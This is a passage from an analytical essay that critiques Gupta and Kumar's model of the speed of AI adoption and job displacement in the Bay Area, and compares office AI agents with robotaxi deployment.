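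Gupta and Kumar chose a κ of 0.85 for the Bay Area and did not estimate it from data. They defend it as lying between two other figures. They fitted the lower one, 0.25, to nine years of McKinsey surveys about AI of every kind. They derived the upper one, about 2.1, from a prediction by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications with built-in agents would rise from under 5 percent to 40 percent in a year. A third series, AI's share of job postings on Indeed, gave 0.13.

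The curve also puts Bay Area adoption at about 62 percent in early 2025. That September, almost 10 percent of firms nationwide told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bay Area is surely ahead of the country, but in a mid-2025 survey that Gupta and Kumar themselves use as evidence, 62 percent of companies were at least experimenting with agents and only 23 percent were scaling them up.

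They tested how much the speed matters. With a κ of 0.40, 2.5 percent of occupations in the Bay Area pass the moderate line by 2027, and with 1.20, 87.3 percent do. That 35-fold difference overstates the sensitivity, because adoption rises only from 69 to 89 percent between the two runs. Most occupations score close to 0.35, so a small change pushes nearly all of them over the line. Reporting average scores, or jobs, would have avoided this exaggeration. The test also left out the κ of 0.25 from the McKinsey surveys, at which no occupations would pass by 2027.

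Gupta and Kumar also checked their scores against changes in employment from 2023 to 2024 and found no relationship. They attributed this to timing and predicted a stronger link in the next year's data. In early 2025, employment in finance, law and business support did fall while healthcare employment grew, but healthcare has been growing for reasons that have little to do with AI. The order of the regions was the same in every run, with the Bay Area first and New York last, but Gupta and Kumar had built that order into the curves by giving each region its own speed, ceiling and midpoint.

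### What driverless cars can teach

Robotaxi forecasts are the best recent example of combining capacity with a date, but the longest delay in deploying robotaxis does not apply to most office work. That delay came from making the cars safe enough to drive alone, since a car has to drive correctly nearly all the time and a collision can't be undone. An AI support agent that handles 85 percent of conversations correctly is already useful, because the other customers can reach a person. Displacement in offices can therefore begin while the software is still unreliable and proceed gradually.

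Some office work is closer to driving, because a second attempt won't fix an agent's mistake, such as wiring money to the wrong account, deleting a database or telling a patient the wrong dose. Until agents are very reliable, s will probably stay near zero for these tasks, and employers will want a person to approve each action.

Forecasters of AI agents can also make the robotaxi forecasters' other mistakes, such as overstating each unit's daily output and trusting company plans. Like robotaxis, agents can all fail at once because of a single software fault, so a company that runs its whole support desk on one model needs people who can step in, which raises v.

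Robotaxis were also easier to adopt than AI agents are, because passengers hail them with an app, as with Uber, and nobody has to redesign a business first. The growth of Waymo's fleet since the summer of 2024, at such a small share of travel, corresponds to a κ of about 0.8. If agents spread through customer service at that speed, a quarter of the jobs would be gone in 2032. The date could be earlier because software is far cheaper to copy than a car, or later because companies have more to rearrange than passengers do.
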